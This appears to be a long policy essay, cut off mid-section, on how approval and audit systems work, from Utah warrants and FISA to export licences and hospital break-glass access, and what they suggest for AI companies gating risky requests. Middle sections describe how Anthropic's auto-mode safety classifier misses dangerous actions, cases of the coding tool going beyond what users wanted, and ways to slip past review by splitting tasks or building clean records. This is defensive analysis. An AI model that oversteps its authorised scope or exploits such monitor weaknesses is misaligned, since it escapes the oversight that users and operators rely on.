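*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest quantitative study of warrants so far, analysed 33,465 applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. About 120 judges reviewed them. The software recorded to the second when a judge opened each application and when they decided it.

The judges approved 93% of applications on the first try and 98% eventually, excluding those that the police withdrew. With withdrawals included, the figures are 90% and 97%, so about ten applications in 100 failed at first and seven of those ten later succeeded. The review did some good in those seven cases if the officers added missing facts, but not if they simply tried again, and the final figures show only an approval either way. The researchers couldn't check which had happened, because they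 had no access to the text of refused applications. Utah's courts said they don't keep it, and the state's public safety department said it deletes electronic warrant records after 21 days.

Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. These times include preparing the warrant, so the judges spent even less time reading. A typical approved application had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges read legal documents faster and can skip standard phrases, but the researchers still estimate that they skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the approved applications. Many were too long to read in the time taken, even counting only the words that stated facts.

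They also tested several innocent explanations. Some warrants, such as those for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, are nearly identical, and a judge who has already refused an application may need to check only what changed when it is resubmitted. Leaving out these simpler cases made little difference to the results.

Their weakest evidence is that judges seemed to take no longer over long applications than short ones. The correlation between length and time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But some approvals took many hours, up to 43, presumably because a judge left the application open, and a few extreme values like these can hide a real pattern. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant and other factors, each extra 600 words was associated with about one extra minute. Judges did spend more time on longer applications,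 then, but 600 words a minute is closer to skimming than to reading.

Refusals took about seven minutes, more than twice as long as approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. The software may explain part of the gap, because a judge who refuses has to give a reason, while one who approves signs a mostly prefilled warrant.

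The differences between judges are harder to explain away. Within a single district, some approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. If they were getting similar applications, either the lenient judges were making false approvals or the strict ones were making false refusals. Several officers said they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. That would have given the lenient judges weaker applications, which makes their near-perfect approval rates look worse.

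The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people, but didn't explain in their application what the DNA would show. The researchers then read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't identify the phone's owner or location, so in theory it covered any phone that matched the description. The researchers think this mistake was probably harmless.

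They give no overall rate of false approvals, so we know that the judges miss defects but not how often. They also acknowledge assuming, reasonably, that some applications fall short of the legal standard. They conclude that the average judge isn't purely rubber-stamping, which seems right, although a few judges whose typical review lasts about a minute may come close. Electronic warrants can't be the only reason for the speed. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, and the median decision took two minutes and 12 seconds.

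### What counts as a refusal

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the FISA court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance that it received in 2025, and changed the orders in only eight. By that count, critics who call the court a rubber stamp seem to be right.

The same letter gives the courts' own figures, which are based on the proposed applications the government submits before its final ones. The court received 257 of these for surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39%. These figures include changes made before the final filing and proposals the government withdrew after learning that the court wouldn't grant them. A 2015 law requires the courts to publish such figures every year in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's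 Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

A court that changes or refuses 39% of proposals is clearly reading them. The figures don't show how much the changes mattered, since a modification could shorten the surveillance by a month or correct a phrase. They also don't show whether the facts stated in the proposals were true, which was the problem with the Carter Page applications.

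Export licences raise the same difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and denied only 2%, according to Marine Link. The remaining 13% or so were neither approved nor denied. The bureau can return an application without a decision if, for example, information is missing or the exporter doesn't need a licence. The returned applications may have included both dangerous and harmless exports.

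The gap was even wider for American arms exports to South Korea, which a State Department office licenses. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) quotes an official who saw the three denials as a sign of close cooperation between the two countries. But the office had returned almost 28% of the applications because they were incomplete or it needed more information. The office would look very lenient if only denials were counted, but strict if every returned application were counted as a refusal. To judge which is fairer, an outsider would need to know why the office returned the applications and what happened when exporters tried again.

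### Why reviewers stop noticing

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. Someone who keeps finding nothing learns to stop looking sooner, which saves time on the 99 pictures without a tool but makes them more likely to miss the tool in the hundredth.

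Approvers of AI queries would face similar odds if one request in 100 were bad. There is already some evidence from people who approve AI systems' actions. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer, and until recently it asked for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone, like the Utah approval rate, doesn't prove carelessness.

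In an experiment by Anthropic, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

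The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect tiredness as well as the rarity of dangerous commands. A coder who wants to finish a task also differs from an independent approver whose job is to review requests. A professional approver would probably do better, but would have to read many more harmless requests.

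Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for permission requests. Plans may get more attention because they arrive less often and users care about the result. However, people often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% isn't evidence that they are good at spotting danger.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier allows or blocks the riskier commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

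Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and it says auto mode helps its business customers produce about 25% more code changes. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that this interest seems unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice if they get few enough requests to read each one properly.

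### Making the review real

The same experiment suggests measuring approvers by planting bad requests and counting how many they catch. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of fake weapons to pictures of real bags. Of 50 planted requests, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 25 and the lazy one would catch one or two. Planting also makes bad requests more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. An AI company could send its own staff an application with a forged client contract, and a court's administrators could do something similar with warrant applications, provided the software cancelled any fake warrant a judge signed. But the method tests only the tricks the organizers thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognize the fakes.

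A more ordinary remedy is to require written reasons. Utah's system requires a reason only when a judge refuses, which makes approval the easier choice. It could instead require one sentence on every approval, naming the fact that justified it and the place or person it covered. A judge who had to write that sentence for the rose gold iPhone would probably have noticed what was missing. But if nobody reads the reasons, approvers will start pasting in the same sentence every time. Publishing the reasons would let outsiders notice this, but an approver might have to wait to publish until the police had closed a case or the software's maker had fixed a flaw.

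De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random checks, in which a second judge reviews everything a colleague decided during a particular hour. The check would be more reliable if the second judge didn't know the first judge's decisions, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. It should also include a large share of refusals and very fast approvals. The researchers found that judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, so showing judges their own review times might help before formal audits begin.

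An opposing advocate could find weaknesses that both judges missed, but arguing against 10,000 requests at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours. It makes more sense to use an advocate only for the hardest hundred. Request B, the police profile, is a good candidate because the person profiled doesn't know about it and so can't object. As with the FISA court's amici, the advocate would need access to the police file, not only the application. For request A, the penetration test, calling the client would usually achieve more than a debate.

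Reviewers could also receive fewer requests. Suppose a filter selects 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, and these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. The reviewer now has ten times as long for each request, and about one in 12 is bad instead of one in 100. But the other 20 bad requests go through without anyone reading them. To do better than the careful reviewer who read everything and caught 50, the reviewer must catch more than 50 of the 80, or about 63%. That seems achievable with the extra time, but the organization would have to measure it, since a reviewer might finish early instead of using that time.

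An AI system can act as this filter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A quick check flags any action that might be dangerous, and a slower one then reasons about each flagged action. On 10,000 real actions by the coding tool at Anthropic, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But adding the slower check also meant missing more of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which the tool went beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these, and the two checks together missed 17%.

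This may be a reasonable trade for a coding tool, which constant interruptions would make useless. For request C, the pathogen work, a company might prefer to have a person review everything the quick check flags. At the same error rate, the reviewer would see about 850 harmless requests in 10,000, plus the dangerous ones.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the tool to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A human approver could make a similar mistake by treating a contract to test a client's website as permission to attack the client's payroll system. Both need to check that the permission covers the specific action.

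The coding classifier also doesn't see the tool's explanations, so they can't influence its approvals. An approver has to consider the explanation in request A, but the company could have one system score the exploit's danger without seeing the explanation, and have a person check the explanation against documents and the client's account.

An AI reader needs planted tests as much as a human reader does. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, which matters because the company could otherwise have fixed only the examples it knew about.

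### Audits that find nothing

A clean audit report is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate, because an auditor who missed the bad entries and one who never opened the log would both report finding nothing. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 log entries are bad. An auditor who reads 100 entries, with a 50% chance of recognizing each bad one, has about a 60% chance of finding none.

If the auditor read 1,000 entries, the chance of finding no bad requests would be less than 1%. A clean report would suggest that bad requests were rarer than expected, or that the auditor was skimming. Planting bad entries in the log would help show which was true. Skimming is a particular danger in an audit because bad entries are rare and no requester is waiting for an answer.

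Two auditors who read the same entries separately can estimate how many bad entries they both missed. Suppose one finds six bad entries, the other finds five, and three of these are the same. The second auditor caught three of the first auditor's six, which suggests a catch rate of about half. If so, the second auditor's five are about half of all the bad entries, so there are about ten. Together the auditors found eight different ones, so they probably missed two. The true number could be higher, because some bad entries may look legitimate to everyone.

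A compliance rate therefore means little unless the auditors publish how many entries they read, how they chose them and how long they spent. The FBI's 98.66% is more informative than the same figure from a quick look at a small sample.

Even a careful audit achieves little if nobody uses the results, which was a problem with the FBI's early reviews of its FISA applications. Without revealing anyone's query, an AI company or police department could publish, for example, how many improper queries its auditors found, how many users lost access, and how many victims it notified. If auditors find 40 improper profiles in a year and every analyst responsible keeps using the tool as before, the other analysts will learn that they can ignore the log.

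## Latency: what waiting for approval costs

The average Utah judge decides a warrant application within minutes, a penetration-testing firm may wait two weeks for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and some American exporters have waited more than a year for a licence. Applicants usually spend most of the time preparing the request and waiting in a queue rather than waiting for the review itself, so how carefully reviewers read explains little of the difference.

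Data from American doctors give a rough idea of how long it takes to prepare a request for approval. Health insurers often require doctors to get approval, also called prior authorization, before they will pay for a treatment. In the American Medical Association's *AMA survey* of 1,000 physicians, the average doctor made 40 of these requests a week, which took the doctor and staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes each. That figure may be too high, since the association campaigns against the practice and busy people may overestimate time spent on work they resent. Still, a security tester who had to justify every exploit would lose some time even if the approver answered instantly.

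### Why queues grow so fast

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour, or one every six minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

W = 1/(μ − λ).

Here μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
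|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue never settles and the wait keeps growing.

The reviewer can't use a quiet morning to read requests that will arrive in the afternoon, so idle time is lost. If 20 extra requests arrive together, the reviewer can clear them only with the capacity that normal arrivals leave over. For a reviewer who can handle 10 requests an hour, clearing the extra work takes about 20 hours if 9 requests normally arrive each hour, and about 200 hours if 9.9 do.

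The same formula shows why a long queue encourages rubber-stamping. If a reviewer who receives 9.9 requests an hour cuts the time spent on each from six minutes to five, they can handle 12 an hour, and the average wait falls from ten hours to less than 30 minutes. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see a large improvement, even if the reviews had become less careful.

Sharing a queue also shortens the wait without shortening the reviews. If two reviewers have separate queues and each gets 9 requests an hour, applicants wait an hour on average for a decision. If the reviewers share one queue, the average is about 32 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Having software give each request to whoever is free also prevents applicants from holding requests back for a lenient reviewer, as some Utah officers did.

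Urgent requests can go to the front of the queue. If one of every nine requests arriving in an hour is urgent, it waits about six minutes for its review to start, while the wait for the others rises only from 54 minutes to about 60. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a fast lane like this for exports urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. Exporters must briefly justify the request. Without some check on such claims, everyone would call their request urgent and the fast lane would be no faster than the ordinary queue.

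These methods don't help much with the volume of requests that a large AI service could produce. If a service answered a billion requests a day and its classifiers flagged one in 1,000, people would have to review a million requests a day. At three minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 people working eight-hour days without a break. Keeping the queue short by having reviewers busy only 80% of the time would take about 7,800 people. Facebook has used about 15,000 people to review posts, so a big company could hire enough reviewers, but it would struggle to find thousands who can judge an exploit or a virology question.

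### Warrants in minutes

Federal judges have been able to issue warrants by telephone since 1977. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to make a general exception to the warrant requirement for drawing a suspected drunk driver's blood, even though the alcohol disappears while police wait. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing separately, noted that Utah judges had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes, and that judges in one Kansas county had emailed them back in under 15.

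Those times come from quick cases rather than averages. But Utah had about 120 judges for some 37 electronic applications a day, so an application seldom had many others ahead of it. The wait also did limited damage. Blood alcohol falls by roughly 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour, so a half-hour wait lowers it by 0.01 points at most, and an expert can often estimate the earlier level. An hour's delay would do far more harm to a hospital while an attacker was encrypting its computers.

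### The export backlog

Exporters wait longer partly because several departments may review a licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security has nine days for an initial review, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The bureau's *Procedures for processing license applications* require it to resolve every application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

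The average wait was 38 days in fiscal 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work in 2025. On these figures, nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office, though its critics often compare the 62 days with the 38.

The average can also understate how long applicants waited in 2025. It covers only the applications the bureau processed, about 30,500, which is a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. An application that has been waiting for 400 days doesn't raise the average until the bureau decides it.

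In February 2025, officials told licensing officers to "hold without action" all new export licence applications, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. By August, thousands were stalled, and one US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, as Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) reported. Even licences to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics.

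The bureau was also short of staff. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its workforce. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors found the bureau had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, despite a much larger workload.

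The delays continued into 2026. CSIS, a Washington research institute, surveyed 31 exporters between January and March, and 56% of those who gave a figure said their licence reviews averaged more than 180 days. Firms with China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the rest. Zheng surveyed 31 companies in July for the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms that trade with China (*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, 2026). About two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

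The two surveys show that some companies wait far longer than 62 days. They can't establish the typical wait because both are small, industry groups had an interest in the results, and frustrated companies were more likely to answer.

Several firms told CSIS that their applications to export to China had reached the last stage and were waiting for the bureau's leaders to settle on a policy. Hiring more reviewers won't shorten this kind of wait. The exporter can't appeal, because no decision has been made. If the bureau wants to stop a sale, leaving the application undecided works as well as denying it and isn't counted in the denial rate.

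In April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill directing the bureau to decide within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The bureau already had a 90-day deadline, so the bill's audit and its requirement to report to Congress may matter more, since a deadline is easy to miss when missing it has no consequence. It would be safer to pass overdue requests to a second approver and publish how many are overdue than to approve them automatically. Automatic approval would be dangerous for an exploit, because an attacker could flood the queue with junk requests and wait for the deadline to pass.

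### What doctors say about insurers

The American Medical Association's survey also found that 95% of physicians thought insurers' approval requirements delayed necessary care, and 26% said the requirements had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalization, a permanent impairment or a death.

The insurers' own figures suggest much shorter waits. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health research organization KFF, found that large insurers took a median of about one day to decide a standard request in 2025, when the law allowed 14 or 15 days.

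Both accounts can be true. The median doesn't show how long the slower half of requests take. Insurers start timing when they receive a request, so their figures leave out the doctor's preparation, and they also exclude prescription drugs. The 26% is the share of doctors who reported such an event, not the share of requests that caused one. A doctor who makes 40 requests a week makes about 2,000 a year, so one such event in a year would be one request in about 2,000.

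A refusal can also turn a one-day decision into a long wait. Insurers denied 12% to 18% of standard requests, depending on the type of plan. Few patients appealed, but insurers ruled for the patient in 43% to 67% of the appeals they decided. Some of the overturned denials were probably wrong, while others may have resulted from a missing document. To find out how long honest testers wait, an AI company should therefore measure the time from first application to final approval, including any refusals in between.

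### The blood test and the missing form

Clozapine is a drug for people with schizophrenia whom other medicines haven't helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In Finland in the 1970s, eight patients died after developing an extreme form of neutropenia. When the United States approved the drug in 1989, it therefore required patients to get regular blood tests.

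*Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* describes a federal program under which patients had a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. The doctor entered each result in a database, and the pharmacy checked the database before handing over the drug. If the record wasn't up to date, the patient didn't get the drug. The program has since ended, although the tests continue.

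Because the pharmacy was checking a record, it could refuse a patient with healthy blood and a missing form just as it would a patient in danger. Going without clozapine can itself be serious. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking stopping successful treatment with relapse and hospitalization.

Getting clozapine became even harder in November 2021, when a new version of the program required doctors and pharmacists to certify themselves again. So many people called for help that they faced long waits, and that month the government told pharmacists it wouldn't object if they supplied the drug without the program's authorization. According to Psychiatry Online, 66% of prescribers have reported trouble getting clozapine for patients since the change.

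Sarpatwari and colleagues surveyed 196 doctors who had recently prescribed clozapine. Sixty percent said the blood-test requirement often delayed treatment, yet 68% thought its advantages outweighed its drawbacks. But the survey left out doctors whom the paperwork had deterred from prescribing the drug at all, and they might have been much less positive.

In November 2024, outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 14 to 1 that the requirement to monitor, document and verify clozapine patients' blood test results through the program was unnecessary (Psychiatric Times, *FDA Committees Vote to Dismiss Clozapine REMS*). In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting people to take part, and on 13 June it formally ended the program (FDA, 2025). It said that the risk remained, but that doctors now understood it better than in 1989, the label's warnings were enough, and the program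 could keep patients from getting the drug. The FDA still recommends the blood tests.

It is less clear how much access has improved. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined records of about 200,000 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions didn't jump when the policy changed, but it rose gradually afterward. The average went from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 patients a month.

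The rate rose by about half even though new prescriptions fell from 154 a month to 140, because the number of patients in the calculation fell by roughly 40%. If the patients who dropped out of the data were less likely to start clozapine anyway, the rate could have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the policy. Its results are consistent with better access but are weak evidence for it.

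An AI company could copy the FDA's solution by requiring testers to keep a signed contract for every job and checking a sample of the contracts later, rather than delaying each exploit until the paperwork is uploaded. This would work for honest testers who are busy. It would be a mistake to rely on it alone against attackers, because clozapine patients and their doctors want to avoid a fatal infection, whereas attackers want the harm the check is meant to prevent.

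### Permission to act first

FISA, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act and the EU's AI Act all allow emergency approval, but on different terms.

| | FISA surveillance | UK interception warrant | EU live face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attorney general finds an emergency that can't wait for a court order, and facts that would justify one | The person issuing the warrant sees an urgent need | A justified urgent situation in which police can't realistically get approval first |
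| Deadline | The government applies to the court within seven days | A judicial commissioner decides by the third working day after the warrant's issue | Police request approval within 24 hours |
| If the approver refuses | Surveillance stops. The government can't use the results in court or, with a narrow exception for threats to life or safety, use information about Americans without their consent | Interception stops as soon as possible. The commissioner may order the agency to destroy the material or limit its use | Police stop immediately and delete all the data and results |

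The EU's 24-hour deadline is the shortest, but it applies only to requesting approval. The Act doesn't say how quickly the approver must answer, so a slow court could leave the cameras searching for days. Britain's deadline of three working days covers the decision itself. FISA surveillance without an order must end after seven days at the latest, so the government has to stop if the court hasn't approved it by then.

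In each case, urgency changes only the timing of approval. The attorney general still needs facts that would support an ordinary order, and must tell a judge when giving emergency approval. A British agency still needs a warrant, though it can start before a judge gives the second approval required by the double lock. These conditions make it harder to use an emergency as an excuse for a weak case.

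The EU has the strictest rule on results, but officers can still remember what they delete. If police find a man at a demonstration and the court refuses approval the next day, they can delete the match and still know where he was. FISA's ban on using the information addresses this more directly, although it is hard to prove that an investigator used what they remembered.

### Breaking the glass

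Hospitals let people act before getting approval far more often than courts do. An emergency room doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient she has never treated. Many record systems would normally block her, but let her override the block by giving a reason. Staff call this "breaking the glass", after old fire alarms. The system logs the override so that someone can check it later.

Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of these overrides at hospitals in central Norway in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). About 43% of users had used an override, and staff had opened the records of 54% of patients that way. Most of the reasons staff gave were ready-made or uninformative. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that overrides were too common to count as exceptions and that the log was too large and vague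 to audit for misuse.

The staff probably weren't all snooping. If nearly half of them needed an override within a month, the ordinary access rules didn't fit their work, and the sensible response was to fix the rules. The study is also old and covers one region's system. But an emergency button in an AI system could be overused in the same way. If it saved testers a two-week wait, they would press it routinely, and real emergencies would be indistinguishable from routine use in the log.

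A provider could prevent this by limiting overrides to the number its auditors can read. If the auditors have time for 50 a week and users make 500, the provider should find out why before it hires more auditors. It should also require users to explain each override in their own words, as the FBI eventually did for its searches.

### When could an AI system answer first?

Answering before approval is fairly safe when a later refusal can still take away most of what the requester gained. In request B, suppose a child has been kidnapped and the police analyst wants to know where the suspect's car is. The child could die during an hour's wait. If a judge later finds that the police had no good reason, a court can exclude the evidence and the police can delete the answer. The driver can't regain his lost privacy, but the loss is small if the system reported only the car's location. The emergency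 doesn't justify a full profile of his friends, purchases and religion.

A court has no such remedy for requests A and C, because it can't take back an exploit or a laboratory protocol by refusing approval the next morning.

The person asking can still have a real emergency. A hospital under cyberattack may need a model to analyse the malware within minutes. But it mostly needs to know how the malware works, how to stop it and how to restore its systems. The provider can give that help immediately and hold back a new working exploit until someone has approved it. If a researcher pricks a finger while handling a virus, the model should explain first aid at once but doesn't need to explain how to make the virus spread more easily.

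Waiting also does less harm when the project is long. If request C involves six months of laboratory work, a biologist can apply while ordering materials, and a ten-day review may not delay the work at all. Review may therefore disrupt request C the least, even though it is the most dangerous of the three. The delay becomes serious if every follow-up question needs another ten days, because laboratory work often depends on the previous day's result.

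An emergency permission for an AI system should limit its targets and the number of answers, as well as how long it lasts. Seven days makes sense for a wiretap on one phone, but Claude made thousands of requests in the 2025 spying campaign, often several a second. A better permission might cover one named server and 20 answers, with a review the next working day.

### Approving the user or project once

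The most effective way to shorten the queue is to exempt some requests from approval. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, exempting about a fifth would leave 8 an hour and cut the average time to a decision on the remaining requests from ten hours to 30 minutes.

Some insurers issue "gold cards", which KFF explains let doctors with a consistently high approval rate, such as 90%, skip at least some approval requests. The remaining requests come from doctors with weaker records, so the approval rate may fall even though the insurer hasn't become stricter.

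A good record shows only that past requests were sound. A doctor could earn a gold card, which exempts them from prior authorization, and then prescribe more carelessly without anyone reviewing the requests that showed it. An attacker could send harmless queries for months to win an exemption, then use it for a harmful one. An AI company should keep reviewing a random sample of exempt users' queries and end the exemption if the work changes.

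The validated end-user program also lets export officials approve some foreign facilities once instead of licensing each shipment. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security removed three Chinese facilities from the program at the end of 2025. The bureau can withdraw such an approval when its policy changes, but a facility that has planned around the approval then has to wait for licences.

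Approving a project is a compromise between approving a user and approving every request. For request A, an approver could call the client, confirm the contract and allow exploits against 12 named servers for ten working days. The tester might send 200 requests in that time without waiting again. Software would compare each target with the list, and the tester would need a new approval to target a thirteenth server. The approver would no longer judge each exploit, so the provider would still want a classifier to stop any that were far more destructive than the test required.

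Project approval is riskier for request C, because the dangerous parts of an experiment are harder to list than servers. A vaccine project may start with harmless questions and drift towards making a virus spread between animals. The approver could allow only the first stage and require a new decision before the biologist changes the virus, the host or the property under study. The biologist would then wait a few times in six months, at predictable points.

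## Evasion: how requests escape approval and audit

People who expect a refusal or don't want to wait for approval may try to get around it. They can lie to approvers, who mostly read what applicants choose to send them, or use a substitute that needs no approval. Audit is weak when nobody recorded the request, or when the offender is out of reach by the time someone reads the record. Neither control covers requests made elsewhere.

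| Form of evasion | What happens to approval | When audit still works |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the act | Nobody asks for it | The system records the act under its new name |
| Buying the same information | Nobody asks for it | The buyer logs how it uses what it bought |
| Choosing a lenient approver | Someone less careful grants it | An auditor can see every approver's records together |
| Lying about the user or purpose | The approver grants it on false facts | The auditor checks facts outside the log and can still reach the liar |
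| Switching supplier | Nobody asks for it | Almost never, because the first supplier has no record |

### Redefining the act

In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to export certain chips to China. The rule covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which included Nvidia's A100. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and so needed no licence. It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The government changed the rule in October 2023 to cover both chips.

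Nvidia did not break any rules by doing this, but for about a year Chinese companies could buy chips that could do much of the work the government had wanted to prevent.

Renting chips had a similar effect, because the export rules mostly covered where a chip went, not who used it over the internet. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this. Redefinition can also happen without any plan to evade, as when the FBI decided that filtering its search results by person was not a new search.

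A rule is harder to get around if it describes the result rather than the wording of the request. If police needed approval for a "profile" in request B, analysts could ask for a "summary". A rule covering any answer that reveals a named person's movements over more than a day would apply to both. An analyst could still ask about one day at a time. Someone can split a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests, which is a reason to review whole accounts rather than single requests.

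### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. Many phone apps also collect location data, which data brokers sell. Records that the ACLU obtained from the Department of Homeland Security and published in 2022 contained about 336,000 location points from phones across North America. They included 113,654 points from one area of the southwestern United States over three days in 2018.

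No judge had approved these purchases, and the department's own controls were weak. Its Inspector General reported in 2023 that three of its agencies had bought and used such data without following the required privacy procedures. One employee had apparently used the data to track coworkers.

An agency can set its own approval rule for searching data it has bought. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its purchased location data. It had given that permission five times in two and a half years. But the agency could drop the rule at any time, because it didn't believe the Constitution required a warrant.

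Government lawyers argue that a purchase isn't a search, since the broker sells the data willingly. *Chatrie* weakens that argument, because the Court protected even a short location history. But the police in that case got the data by serving a warrant on Google, so the decision doesn't settle whether buying it is a search.

In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted the first state ban in 2025. A 2024 federal law forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries, but doesn't stop them from selling it to American police.

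A warrant requirement for request B would therefore have to cover data the police buy as well as data they collect. Otherwise, it would give them a reason to buy more data.

### Choosing a lenient approver

Douglas McDonald and Kenneth Carlson (2013) analysed 146 million opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies filled in 2008, looking for "doctor shoppers" who collect prescriptions from several doctors. The most extreme 0.7% of patients averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers in the year, and received about 4% of the opioids by weight. Some may have been seriously ill people with complicated care. On average, each prescriber wrote only about three of a patient's 32 prescriptions, so even a careful doctor might not have noticed anything wrong.

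Finding one doctor who approves everything is easier still. In 2010, at the height of the pill mills, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

A lenient approver also indirectly supplies people who never apply. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the medical evidence, cites a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment. Of those who had used OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, 78% said that nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason. Some got it from people with prescriptions.

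Some Utah police officers waited for a favourable reviewer. Within one organization, software could assign each request to a reviewer at random, which would prevent this. Random assignment would not stop an applicant from moving to a more lenient AI company.

### Lying about who will use the chips

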